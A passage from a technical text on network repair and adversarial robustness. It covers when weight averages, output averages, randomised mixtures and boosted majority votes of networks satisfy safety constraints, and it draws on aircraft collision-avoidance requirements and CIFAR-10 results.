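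Averaging the weights of two safe repairs of the same network can produce an unsafe network. Suppose a network computes b·max(0, ax) with a = b = 4, and its output must not exceed 4 for any x between 0 and 1. At x = 1 it outputs 16. One repair lowers a to 1 and another lowers b to 1, so each repaired network outputs at most 4. Their average has a = b = 2.5 and outputs 6.25 at x = 1, which exceeds the limit by 2.25.

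How much averaging can hurt depends on how far apart the networks are. Let θ̄ be their average and S² their mean squared distance from it. If the violation's curvature in θ is at most C in every direction, then

g(θᵢ, x) ≥ g(θ̄, x) + ⟨∇, θᵢ − θ̄⟩ − (C/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient at θ̄. The differences θᵢ − θ̄ add up to zero, so averaging over the networks removes the gradient term and leaves

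g(θ̄, x) ≤ (average of g(θᵢ, x)) + CS²/2.

In the example, C = 1 and S² = 4.5 at x = 1, so the bound allows a violation of exactly 2.25. If the two repaired networks had been a tenth as far apart, the bound would have been 0.0225, and retraining each with that much margin would have made the average safe. (This argument assumes that no ReLU switches on or off between the networks, because the curvature is unbounded where one does.)

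The same inequality implies that weight averaging helps little when a mixture is much better than the best single network. If a mixture's worst expected violation is Δ below the pure value, then S² must be at least 2Δ/C, since otherwise the weight average would be a single network that beats the pure value. So whenever this bound guarantees a good weight average, the mixture was not much better than the best single network.

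### Averaging the outputs

The order of the hidden units does not affect an output average. In the two-unit example, both networks output x, so the average of their outputs is also x.

Suppose the violation depends on the network only through its outputs, so that g(θ, x) = c(f(θ, x)) for some function c. Let pᵢ be the weight on network i, and let F(x) = Σ pᵢf(θᵢ, x) be the output average. If c is convex, then at every input

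c(F(x)) ≤ Σ pᵢc(f(θᵢ, x)).

The right-hand side is the mixture's expected violation at x, so any bound on the mixture also applies to the output average. The argument holds even if the violation is not convex in the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that the output average of neural networks is itself a network with one extra layer.

If every network is already safe at x, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the set of safe outputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The table sorts the ten aircraft requirements by whether they meet this condition. The selected advisory is the one with the lowest score.

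| Requirement | Situation | Rule | Convex safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, slow intruder | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | Yes |
| φ2 | Distant, slow intruder | Clear of conflict not highest | No |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict not lowest | No |
| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than one's own aircraft | Clear of conflict not lowest | No |
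| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right lowest | Yes |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict lowest | Yes |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn lowest | No |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left lowest | No |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left lowest | Yes |
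| φ10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict lowest | Yes |

A rule that one advisory must win is convex because it requires several linear inequalities to hold together. A rule that an advisory must not win requires some other advisory to beat it, without saying which, so the safe set is a union of separate pieces. Boetius and colleagues accordingly write φ2 with "or" between its inequalities, and the robustness requirement for their digit network with "and". (Their printed formula for φ2 also compares the clear-of-conflict score with itself, which would make the requirement true of every network. The comparison should cover only the other four scores.)

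The non-convex requirements φ2, φ3 and φ4 each apply to at least 36 networks, while four of the five convex requirements apply to one network each. Altogether, 122 of the 171 combinations of network and requirement involve a non-convex requirement.

φ3 shows how an output average can fail. For brevity, take only three scores, for clear of conflict, weak left and weak right. One network returns (1, 0, 3) and advises a left turn. Another returns (1, 3, 0) and advises a right turn. Both comply. Their average is (1, 1.5, 1.5), which advises clear of conflict with an intruder straight ahead.

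For φ2, φ3 and φ4, the violation is concave in the scores, so the inequality above reverses and the output average's violation is at least the mixture's expected violation. In the three-score example, each network has a violation of −1, but their output average has a violation of 0.5.

An engineer can avoid this problem by training for a stricter, convex requirement. For φ3, it is enough for the clear-of-conflict score to exceed the mean of the other scores, because the lowest of them can't be above their mean. This is one linear inequality, so averaging preserves it. It would have ruled out both networks in the example, whose other two scores have a mean of 1.5. Specifying the direction of the turn would also work. But the stricter requirement excludes some compliant networks, so it could make a feasible repair infeasible.

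### Drawing a network at random

A mixture's guarantee bounds the violation at each fixed input x, averaged over the random draw of the network. This does not mean that the drawn network is likely to satisfy the requirement at x, let alone at every input.

One reason is that a wide margin in one network can offset a failure in another. Suppose that in some encounter one network gives clear of conflict a score of 1,600 and another gives it 600, and the mixture draws them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The limit in φ1 is 1,500, so the expected violation is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. The mixture meets the requirement in expectation but breaks it 90% of the time. For an output average, the same calculation does guarantee compliance, because the averaged score is 0.9 × 1,600 + 0.1 × 600 = 1,500, which is within the limit.

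With a random draw, the remedy is to stop counting the margin by which an output is safe. The clipped violation max(0, g) does this by treating every safe output as zero, and its expected value here is 90. A 0/1 violation is 1 for any failure and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of failure. The optimal mixture depends on which violation is used. In the three-input game from the start, where model A has violations of 2, −2 and 1 and model B has −2, 1 and −1, the optimal mixtures are as follows.

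| Violation measure | Best probability of drawing A | Worst expected value | Highest chance of failure at any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.4 | −0.2 | 60% |
| Clipped | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0/1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Only the signed measure makes this game look solved. The clipped measure's value is well above zero, though it gives a slightly higher chance of failure here because it weights failures by size and A's failure at x₁ is the largest.

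The clipped measure also limits the chance of a large failure. If the expected clipped violation is at most ε, the chance of a violation of δ or more is at most ε/δ at any input. With ε = 1 point, for example, an overshoot of 50 points or more can happen at most 2% of the time. Small violations could still happen on every draw. The 0/1 measure limits those too, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient training can't use it directly.

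With either remedy, the expected value is zero at every input only if every network the mixture might draw is robustly feasible, in which case any one of them would suffice without the mixture. A mixture that is useful because its networks fail on different inputs therefore still has some chance of failing on those inputs.

### One draw or many

The chance of at least one failure grows with each draw. At 1% per query, it reaches 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 independent draws. A controller that draws a new network every second would make 100 draws in under two minutes.

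Drawing a network once per deployment gives different odds. Suppose 100 equally likely networks each fail at exactly one of 100 inputs, and no two fail at the same input. The mixture then has a 1% chance of failing at any given input. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in 100 queries.

| | The same input 100 times | Each of the 100 inputs once |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per deployment | 1% | 100% |
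| A new draw for every query | 63% | 63% |

The expected number of failures is one in all four cases. With a single draw and a repeated input, usually no query fails, but in 1% of deployments every query fails. With a single draw and varied inputs, the deployed network always receives the one input it gets wrong.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. The only data point is at the origin, and an attacker can move it by a distance of up to ε. Each classifier in an infinite family has a straight decision boundary that touches the circle of reachable points at a single place, and the attacker can fool that classifier by moving the point there. Every classifier therefore has the highest possible error under attack. But no two boundaries touch the circle at the same place, so any fixed move has probability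 zero of fooling a classifier drawn at random from all directions, and the mixture's error under attack is zero.

This guarantee gives no protection if the system draws a classifier once and the attacker can then examine it. Each classifier in the mixture has a move that fools it, and an attacker with the weights can find that move. A verifier would also reject every network in the mixture.

Drawing a network at random for every query keeps the current network secret, but the attacker can try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who makes repeated independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. If an input works 1% of the time, 69 attempts give the attacker a better than even chance. If a deterministic system handles the input correctly once, it will do so every time. Lucas and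 colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness where they can.

Frequent draws cause a further problem in physical systems. If one network in a mixture avoids an intruder by turning left and another by turning right, a system that keeps redrawing could alternate between left and right. Each advisory would satisfy φ3, but the aircraft might go almost straight ahead. Drawing one network per encounter avoids this, although the guarantee still covers only the average over encounters.

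### Do randomised ensembles resist attack?

Much of the evidence on mixtures of networks comes from image classification, where researchers have disagreed about whether randomness helps. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has changed the pixels slightly. For a mixture, this is the expected share over the random choice of network. The attacker knows all the networks and their probabilities but not which one will be drawn.

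In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that, with two classes, a mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier. They take a classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and train a second classifier h₂ to do as well as possible on the attacked data. The mixture uses h₁ with a high probability q and h₂ otherwise.

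The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for attacking. In one version, the penalty is λ for each data point the attacker moves, and the theorem requires 1 − q < λ. Moving a point so that it fools only h₂ then gains the attacker 1 − q, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker doesn't move it. The mixture therefore gets the benefit of h₂ without most of its weaknesses. This is a reasonable model of an attacker with a limited budget, but the theorem does not apply to repair, because a violation of a safety requirement counts in full however hard it was to find.

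Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two networks on the CIFAR-10 image set. The first was trained on attacked images (adversarial training), and the second on images crafted to fool the first. The mixture's robust accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone, but its accuracy on unmodified images was three percentage points lower. Against another standard attack at its largest allowed size, the mixture reached 53% and the single network 35%.

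Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the problem lay in the usual attack on a mixture, projected gradient descent on the expected loss. For linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a single classifier whose weights are a combination of the members' weights, and that classifier may not be in the mixture.

For example, suppose two equally likely linear classifiers both get a point right. One classifier's boundary is 0.8 to the west of the point, the other's is 0.8 to the south, and the attacker can move the point by 1. Moving it straight west or straight south fools one classifier, which halves the accuracy. But the gradient of the expected loss points south-west, and a move of 1 in that direction goes only about 0.71 west and 0.71 south. It crosses neither boundary, so the pair appears perfectly robust. More computation doesn't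 help, because with the standard logistic loss the south-west move has the highest expected loss. Consistent with this, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that ten random restarts made the usual attack slightly weaker on their networks.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. For each, it finds the shortest way across that member's decision boundary, adjusts the current perturbation in that direction, and keeps the change if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For a mixture of two-class linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC provably finds a harmful perturbation if one exists. For neural networks, it repeats the procedure with local linear approximations and has no such guarantee.

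The table gives their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255. These mixtures drew the adversarially trained network with probability about 0.9, so the last column gives 90% of that network's accuracy for comparison.

| Architecture | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, usual attack | Mixture, ARC | 90% of the single network |
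|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% | 41.1% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% | 44.3% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% | 46.7% |

Under ARC, every mixture does worse than the single network, and the same was true on three other image sets, including ImageNet. The last two columns are close, which suggests that the second network contributed almost nothing under attack and that the mixture mostly lost accuracy when it drew that network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities for the ResNet-20 mixture, it was best to use the first network every time.

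They also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks aimed at the others. An equal mixture of the three had a robust accuracy of 43.4% under the usual attack but only 14.9% under ARC, which means that a single perturbation left, on average, fewer than one in six of the networks correct. One perturbation can therefore fool all three networks even when attacks aimed at one often fail on the others.

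### When randomness helps

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an exact condition in terms of the matching penny gap, named after the game in which each player does best by being unpredictable. At each data point, the gap is the total probability of the networks that an attacker could fool individually, minus the largest total probability of networks that the attacker could fool with one perturbation. If an attacker could fool either of two equally likely networks but never both at once, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

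A mixture's error under attack equals the average error of its members minus the average gap. It therefore beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error. Pinot and colleagues' mixtures don't beat their best member on CIFAR-10, because the second network is much weaker than the first and the gap is close to zero. The mixture of three networks with different weaknesses does, with a robust accuracy of 14.9%, while each member had about zero against attacks aimed at it. But a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 45.7%, so a mixture can beat poor members and still be less robust than a single network trained another way.

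With two classes, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as the mixture. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture labels x as class 1. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that returns class 1 when h(x) > t. For a data point whose correct class is 0, the attacker's best move against the mixture raises h to the highest value it can reach, M, so the mixture's error is M. The same move fools every threshold classifier with t < M, and no move fools the others. If t is chosen uniformly at random, the average error of the threshold classifiers is therefore also M.

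The argument for class 1 is the same. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers do exactly as well as the mixture on the whole dataset, so at least one does as well or better. For a mixture of M networks, each threshold classifier is a weighted vote, and if the networks are equally likely, there are only M different votes to compare. In the infinite family above, every reachable point gets class 1 with probability 1, so a vote makes no errors. This result does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because attacks carry no penalty here.

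The proof does not extend to three or more classes, where randomness can help. Suppose three equally common data points belong to three different classes, and an attacker can move any two of them to a common location, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must assign one class to each shared location, so it can protect at most one of the three points, and its error under attack is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two candidate classes with equal probability at each shared location. It then classifies every point correctly at least half the time, and its error is 1/2. With two classes, at least two of the three points would share a class and would not conflict.

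*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies such conflicts as set packing problems. It identifies three structural conditions on the data that are necessary for randomness to help, and constructs distributions where randomness significantly reduces the optimal error. These distributions show what is possible with several classes, but not what happens with real images. An error of 1/2 would also be unacceptable in a safety repair, even if no deterministic classifier could match it.

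A more modest reason to use randomised ensembles is that they can save compute. Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduces BARRE, a method for training mixtures from which one network is drawn at random. Its robustness is on a par with that of adversarial training and of a deterministic ensemble, and it uses a fraction of their compute. The saving over an output average arises because a random draw runs only one network per query. This makes the mixture more efficient but leaves its chance of failure on each query unchanged.

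## Majority votes that satisfy every constraint exactly

A network drawn at random from the mixture fails at an input with probability equal to the share of the mixture that fails there. If the networks vote instead, and only two answers are possible, the majority vote is correct wherever less than half of the mixture is wrong. So if the expected 0/1 violation is below 1/2 at every input, the majority vote violates no constraint.

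| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Fails | Complies | Complies |
| Network 2 | Complies | Fails | Complies |
| Network 3 | Complies | Complies | Fails |
| Majority vote | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Each of these networks violates the requirement on at least one of the three inputs, and the best mixture of them still violates it a third of the time on every input. Their majority vote satisfies it on all three inputs.

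### From a small edge to an exact vote

Boosting is a general method for producing such networks. Suppose there are m constraints, each with one right answer out of two. The training oracle has to meet a weak-learning condition. For any weights on the constraints that add up to 1, it must return a network that fails on constraints with total weight at most 1/2 − γ. The edge, γ > 0, is the amount by which the oracle beats random guessing.

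The opponent runs multiplicative weights, whose regret per round is at most √(ln m / (2T)), so at every constraint

(share of the T networks that fail) ≤ 1/2 − γ + √(ln m / (2T)).

The right-hand side is below 1/2 as soon as T > ln(m)/(2γ²), and the vote is then right at all m constraints.

With m = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 346 rounds. The matching step size is 4γ = 0.4, so each failure multiplies a constraint's weight by about 1.49. The bound on the share of failures is 0.4 + 0.0999 = 0.4999, so at most 172 of the 346 networks can fail at any one constraint, and at least 174 are right.

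| Largest weighted failure rate | Edge γ | Rounds for 1,000 constraints | Rounds for 1,000,000 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 56 | 111 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 346 | 691 |
| 49% | 0.01 | 34,539 | 69,078 |

Adding constraints raises the number of rounds only slightly, but a small edge raises it greatly. These figures are worst cases. For the three networks in the first table, which have an edge of 1/6, the formula gives 20 rounds, but an exact training oracle would return each network once in the first three rounds, and their majority vote would already satisfy every constraint.

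The condition is much easier to meet than the near-optimal training that earlier guarantees assumed. If the mixed value of the 0/1 game is 0.1, a trainer can exceed the best possible weighted failure rate by 0.3 in every round and still have an edge of 0.1. It can do worse in some rounds, because the regret bound depends only on the average failure rate over the run.

### When there is no edge

Suppose that, for some weighting of the constraints, every network fails on constraints carrying at least half the total weight. Then in any weighted vote of the networks, at least half the voting power is wrong on average over the constraints, using those same constraint weights. At least half must therefore be wrong on some constraint, and the vote cannot reliably satisfy that constraint. So the weak-learning condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

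Models A and B from the three-input game have this problem. A fails at x₁ and B fails at x₂, so with half the weight on each input, each model fails on half the weight. Contradictory constraints have the same effect. If a list of counterexamples includes one entry that requires a left turn and another that requires a right turn at the same input, no network can satisfy more than half the weight when it is split evenly between them.

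A failure rate of 1/2 or more proves that no majority vote of such networks can satisfy every constraint, but only if the training oracle is exact. Ordinary gradient training doesn't guarantee that, so the engineer can retrain or try a larger architecture. The engineer can also look at which constraints have gathered the most weight, since a mistake in the specification would probably show up there. Counting the votes at each constraint takes little computation, and it may show that the vote satisfies them all even when the edge was too small for the bound to guarantee it.

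### Votes among several actions

The one-half rule does not hold for the aircraft networks, which choose among five advisories. Requirement φ3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. Suppose 40% of the networks choose it anyway, and 15% choose each of the four turns. Fewer than half the networks fail, but "clear of conflict" still wins with the most votes.

If s actions are safe and a share f of the networks fails, the most popular safe action gets at least (1 − f)/s of the votes. It is guaranteed to beat every unsafe action only if f < 1/(s + 1), which is 1/5 for φ3. Boosting can still meet this limit, but the trainer has to keep the weighted failure rate below 1/5 − γ instead of 1/2 − γ. Alternatively, voting in two stages, first on whether to turn and then on which turn, restores the one-half limit for φ3. The grouping has to suit the requirement, so for φ7, which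 forbids both strong turns, the first stage would have to separate strong turns from all other actions.

When exactly one action is right, a plurality can be easier to achieve than a majority, since an action with 40% of the votes beats three others with 20% each. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for its method's ensemble of image classifiers to be right at every perturbation of every training image. For any weighting of the combinations of a training image, a perturbation and one wrong label, some network must choose the right label more often than that wrong label, by a fixed margin.

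The earlier method in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) has a stricter requirement. According to Zhang and colleagues, it counts a network as right on an image only if the network is right on every perturbation of that image. The three networks at the start of this section show the difference. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are perturbations of one image, each network is wrong on one of them, so none has an edge under the stricter count. If the perturbations are instead counted separately with equal weights, each network is right on two of the three, and their majority vote is right on all three.

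### Corrupted inputs and sample size

All these votes are exact only at the listed constraints. In a repair, the vote remains unproven on inputs between the listed points until a verifier has checked it over the whole region. Learning theory studies a different gap, the one between the training sample and new examples. The learner is given a random sample of labelled examples and the ways an attacker could corrupt each one. The goal is a low robust error, which is the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed corruption.

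In 2015, Feige, Mansour and Schapire set up this problem as a zero-sum game in which each example has at most k possible corruptions. Their algorithm keeps separate multiplicative weights over the corruptions of each training example, and in each round an ordinary training oracle fits a classifier to the weighted data. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) restates their result as a guarantee that 4n ln(k)/ε² rounds on n examples produce a mixture of these classifiers within ε of the best possible on the training sample.

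The factor n looks unnecessary. Each example has its own opponent, and if the opponents use the exponential update, averaging their regret bounds gives ln(k)/(2ε²) rounds. With 50,000 examples, 100 corruptions each and ε = 0.1, that is about 230 rounds instead of 92 million.

Replacing the mixture with a majority vote at most doubles the robust error, because the vote is wrong only where at least half the classifiers are wrong. If the mixture's error is low but not zero, the vote may still fail on some training examples.

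To generalize to new examples, the 2015 analysis needed a sample of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴, where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class and δ is the allowed chance of a misleading sample. Attias and colleagues reduce this to order (k log(k)·d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Their bound also covers infinite classes, and they extend it to several labels and to regression. But it grows with k, so it is useless for attacks with unlimited variations. The older bound can also be smaller for a finite class. With ε = 0.1 and d close to log|H|, it is smaller once k passes about 30, ignoring constants.

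### Why one classifier may not be enough

In ordinary learning, a classifier from a class of finite VC dimension that fits enough training data will also do well on new data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) show in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this fails for robust learning. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner (one that must return a member of the class) can learn robustly from any number of examples.

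The construction is simplest for a fixed sample size n. It uses 3n data points with the label +1, whose sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at n flaws, one among the allowed perturbations of each of n points. There is one classifier for every choice of n points, and no two classifiers share a flaw. New examples come from only 2n of the points, so the classifier whose flaws are all perturbations of the other n points is perfectly robust.

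After n examples, at least n of the 2n relevant points are still unseen, and the learner cannot tell them from the irrelevant ones. Whichever classifier it picks, on average at least half of the n flaws are near relevant points, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. The error therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. But a majority vote of any three classifiers is right everywhere, because each perturbation fools at most one of them.

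The class is artificial, and adding the classifier that always answers +1 would remove the difficulty. Nothing in the proof suggests that neural networks behave this way, but the proof does rule out a general theorem that perfect robust training on a large enough sample yields a single robust network. Montasser and colleagues also prove that voting overcomes the problem for every class of finite VC dimension, though their bound on the sample size can be exponential in d.

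### Robust learning from an ordinary learner

The follow-up paper, *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020), builds such votes from a non-robust learner. Its algorithm lists every allowed perturbation of every training example and boosts the learner on the whole list. If the weighted error is at most 1/3 in each round, then after 112 ln N rounds on N listed points, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are correct at every point. (The regret bound above gives the same margin after 40.5 ln N rounds.) Because this fraction exceeds one half, the algorithm can keep a small random subset of the classifiers whose majority vote is still correct at every point.

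That makes the vote exact on the training examples and all their perturbations. The guarantee for new examples needs a separate argument, called sample compression. The algorithm trains each voter on a small subset of the data, so one can reconstruct the whole vote from some k of the n examples, and the other n − k then act as a test set. A vote with robust error above ε passes such a test with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are at most nᵏ ways to choose the k examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is therefore at most

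(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

With n = 50,000, k = 500 and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a vote that is perfect on the training set to fail on up to 10.9% of new examples.

If each example has U perturbations, the required sample size does not depend on U, and the number of calls to the ordinary learner grows as (log U)². For some classes and learners, any such reduction needs at least log U / log(2/ε) calls. This lower bound is weak in practice. With a million perturbations and ε = 0.1, the bound is only five calls, while a single boosting run over 50,000 examples would take about 2,760 rounds.

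### Bagging in place of boosting

Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential sample size with a simpler method. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, uses bagging, which trains classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a vote. Its robust error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtain the same rate by another route, and also the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Up to constant factors, these rates match those of ordinary learning, so robustness needs no extra data in the worst case over classes and distributions.

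In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the data, and each classifier fits every perturbation of the examples in its subset. For each example, they then take a majority vote of only the classifiers trained without it. Suppose that for q of the n examples, this vote is wrong at some perturbation of the example. At least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong there, while every classifier trained with it is right. If a classifier makes a mistake at one of these q points, the corresponding example must therefore have been missing from its training subset.

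Counting the mistakes shows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a classifier with at least q/5 mistakes. Any one pattern of that many mistakes can come from at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets, since all the misclassified examples must be missing from the subset. A class of VC dimension d allows at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q ≥ d. These bounds can all hold only if q ≤ 60d, so at most 60d of the n examples can cause a leave-one-out failure, however many perturbations each one has.

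The constant matters for a network. If an aircraft network's VC dimension were equal to its number of parameters, about 13,300, then 60d would be roughly 800,000, and the bound would guarantee nothing for smaller samples. Training on all 2ⁿ subsets is impractical, but a random selection is enough. Montasser's method needs a number of robust training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. The dual dimension can be as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, and Montasser proves that for some classes one run fewer than the dual dimension is too few, no matter how much data there is. The runs can be done in parallel, whereas rounds of boosting must run one after another.

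### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

The learner still needs a way to train robustly on a sample. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that does not know which perturbations are allowed and can learn about them only through a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns an allowed perturbation that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. It is therefore a counterexample oracle that handles one example at a time.

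The basic algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, an online learner updates on it, and the algorithm stops after a full pass without one. The learner misclassifies each counterexample, so a mistake bound limits the number of updates, as it did for the perceptron. The best possible bound for a class of classifiers is its Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner while keeping all labels consistent with some classifier in the class. With that learner, CycleRobust receives at most L counterexamples, makes about nL oracle calls on n examples, and ends with zero robust error on the training set. A sample of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε then gives robust error at most ε on new examples, with probability at least 1 − δ.

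For a finite class, L is at most log₂|H|. The proof uses another majority vote, this time among all classifiers that agree with the labels so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, the learner discards the classifiers that were wrong, which are at least half of those voting. An aircraft network with 13,300 weights of 32 bits each belongs to a class of at most 2⁴²⁵⁶⁰⁰ networks, so this learner makes at most 425,600 mistakes. Running it is infeasible because it would have to evaluate all those networks.

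With real-valued parameters, L can be infinite even for a single threshold on a line, because an opponent can keep placing inputs in the interval where the threshold might still be. The endless sequence of counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 in the earlier one-parameter repair was possible for the same reason. Montasser and colleagues show that a class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle for every set of perturbations exactly when L is finite. For a class of thresholds, the learner needs a number of oracle calls proportional to L, even if it knows the distribution of uncorrupted examples.

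A more complicated algorithm in the same paper needs a sample whose size depends on the VC and dual VC dimensions instead of L, but its number of oracle calls is exponential in both dimensions. Montasser's 2026 result makes that number polynomial in both, though still proportional to L.

The mistake bound also holds for imperfect attackers. If a deployed classifier updates after every successful attack and someone supplies the right label, no attacker can succeed more than L times in total. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but in collision avoidance each mistake could be an accident.

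### Boosted neural networks

Abernethy and colleagues reported in 2021 that boosting beat the leading robust training methods in a fraction of their training time. A year later, Zhang and colleagues compared that method, which they call RobBoost, with their own MRBoost. Both methods trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, adding them one at a time, against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Each new network started either from random weights or from the previous network's weights. The two baselines trained a larger model all at once.

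| Method | Robust accuracy, one network | Robust accuracy, final model | Ordinary accuracy, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | – | 51.7% | 82.6% |
| One ResNet-152 | – | 52.3% | 82.7% |
| RobBoost, random start | 51.1% | 52.9% | 81.4% |
| RobBoost, previous weights | 51.0% | 53.3% | 82.8% |
| MRBoost, random start | 51.8% | 54.1% | 85.4% |
| MRBoost, previous weights | 51.9% | 54.4% | 86.2% |

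Boosting beat a single large model by only a few points. Much of MRBoost's lead in robust accuracy came from its loss function, which already put it 0.8 to 0.9 points ahead with one network. Adding four more networks raised robust accuracy by 2.3 to 2.5 points for MRBoost and 1.9 to 2.3 for RobBoost. The benefit was clearer in ordinary accuracy, which rose by more than four points with MRBoost and hardly changed with RobBoost.

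These results fall far short of an exact vote. The table gives accuracy on test images, which the boosting theorem does not cover, and five rounds are far too few for the theorem even on the training set. An image has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take up to 17 values under attack, so 50,000 images give up to 50,000 × 17³⁰⁷² constraints. The logarithm of that number is about 8,700, but with two classes and an edge of 0.1, the formula requires about 436,000 networks. The practical version of MRBoost also averages the networks' scores instead of counting votes, and it trains on one strong attack per image, whereas the theorem requires weights over all perturbations.

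Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether combining bagging with adversarially trained networks reduces the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Their results are purely theoretical, and they leave that experiment to others.

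## How many oracle calls and how many networks are needed

The guarantees so far require anywhere from three networks to several hundred thousand. Tighter proofs would not reduce the large numbers much, because some problems require that many oracle calls. Actual repairs seem to need far fewer.

### The upper bounds side by side

| Method | Assumptions | What the bound counts | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
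| Gradient steps on the model, any counterexample above ε | g convex in θ, a feasible model exists | Counterexamples | (GD/ε)² | One ε-feasible model |
| Gradient steps on the model, worst-case oracle | g convex in θ | Worst-case searches | (GD/ε)² | One model within ε of the pure value |
| Gradient steps on the input, training oracle | g convex in θ and concave in x | Training runs | (GD/ε)² | An average model that is 2ε-feasible |
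| Gradient steps on both | g convex in θ and concave in x | Gradient steps | Order 1/ε² | An average model that is ε-feasible |
| Multiplicative weights, training oracle | m constraints, violations between 0 and 1 | Training runs | 2 ln(m)/ε² | A mixture within ε of the mixed value in expectation |
| Boosting | m constraints, two answers, edge γ | Training runs | ln(m)/(2γ²) | A majority vote that is right at all m constraints |
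| Retraining on the whole list | n bounded parameters, exact trainer | Counterexamples | (1 + 2GD/ε)ⁿ | One ε-feasible model |

G and D refer to the inputs when the opponent takes the gradient steps, and to the parameters otherwise.

The tolerance ε has the largest effect. Apart from the exponential bound and the boosting bound, every entry grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of calls. The number of calls depends on the size of ε relative to the range of possible violations, often called the width. The violation can change by at most GD across the allowed set, so the range is at most GD/ε times the tolerance. Multiplicative weights assumes a range of 1, so if an aircraft network can exceed its limit by up to 1,000 points and the engineer tolerates 10, the rescaled ε is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

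Halving the diameter of the search region cuts the number of oracle calls to a quarter, as does doubling the tolerance. The number of constraints, m, matters much less, since squaring it only doubles the number of training runs.

### Covering a continuous region

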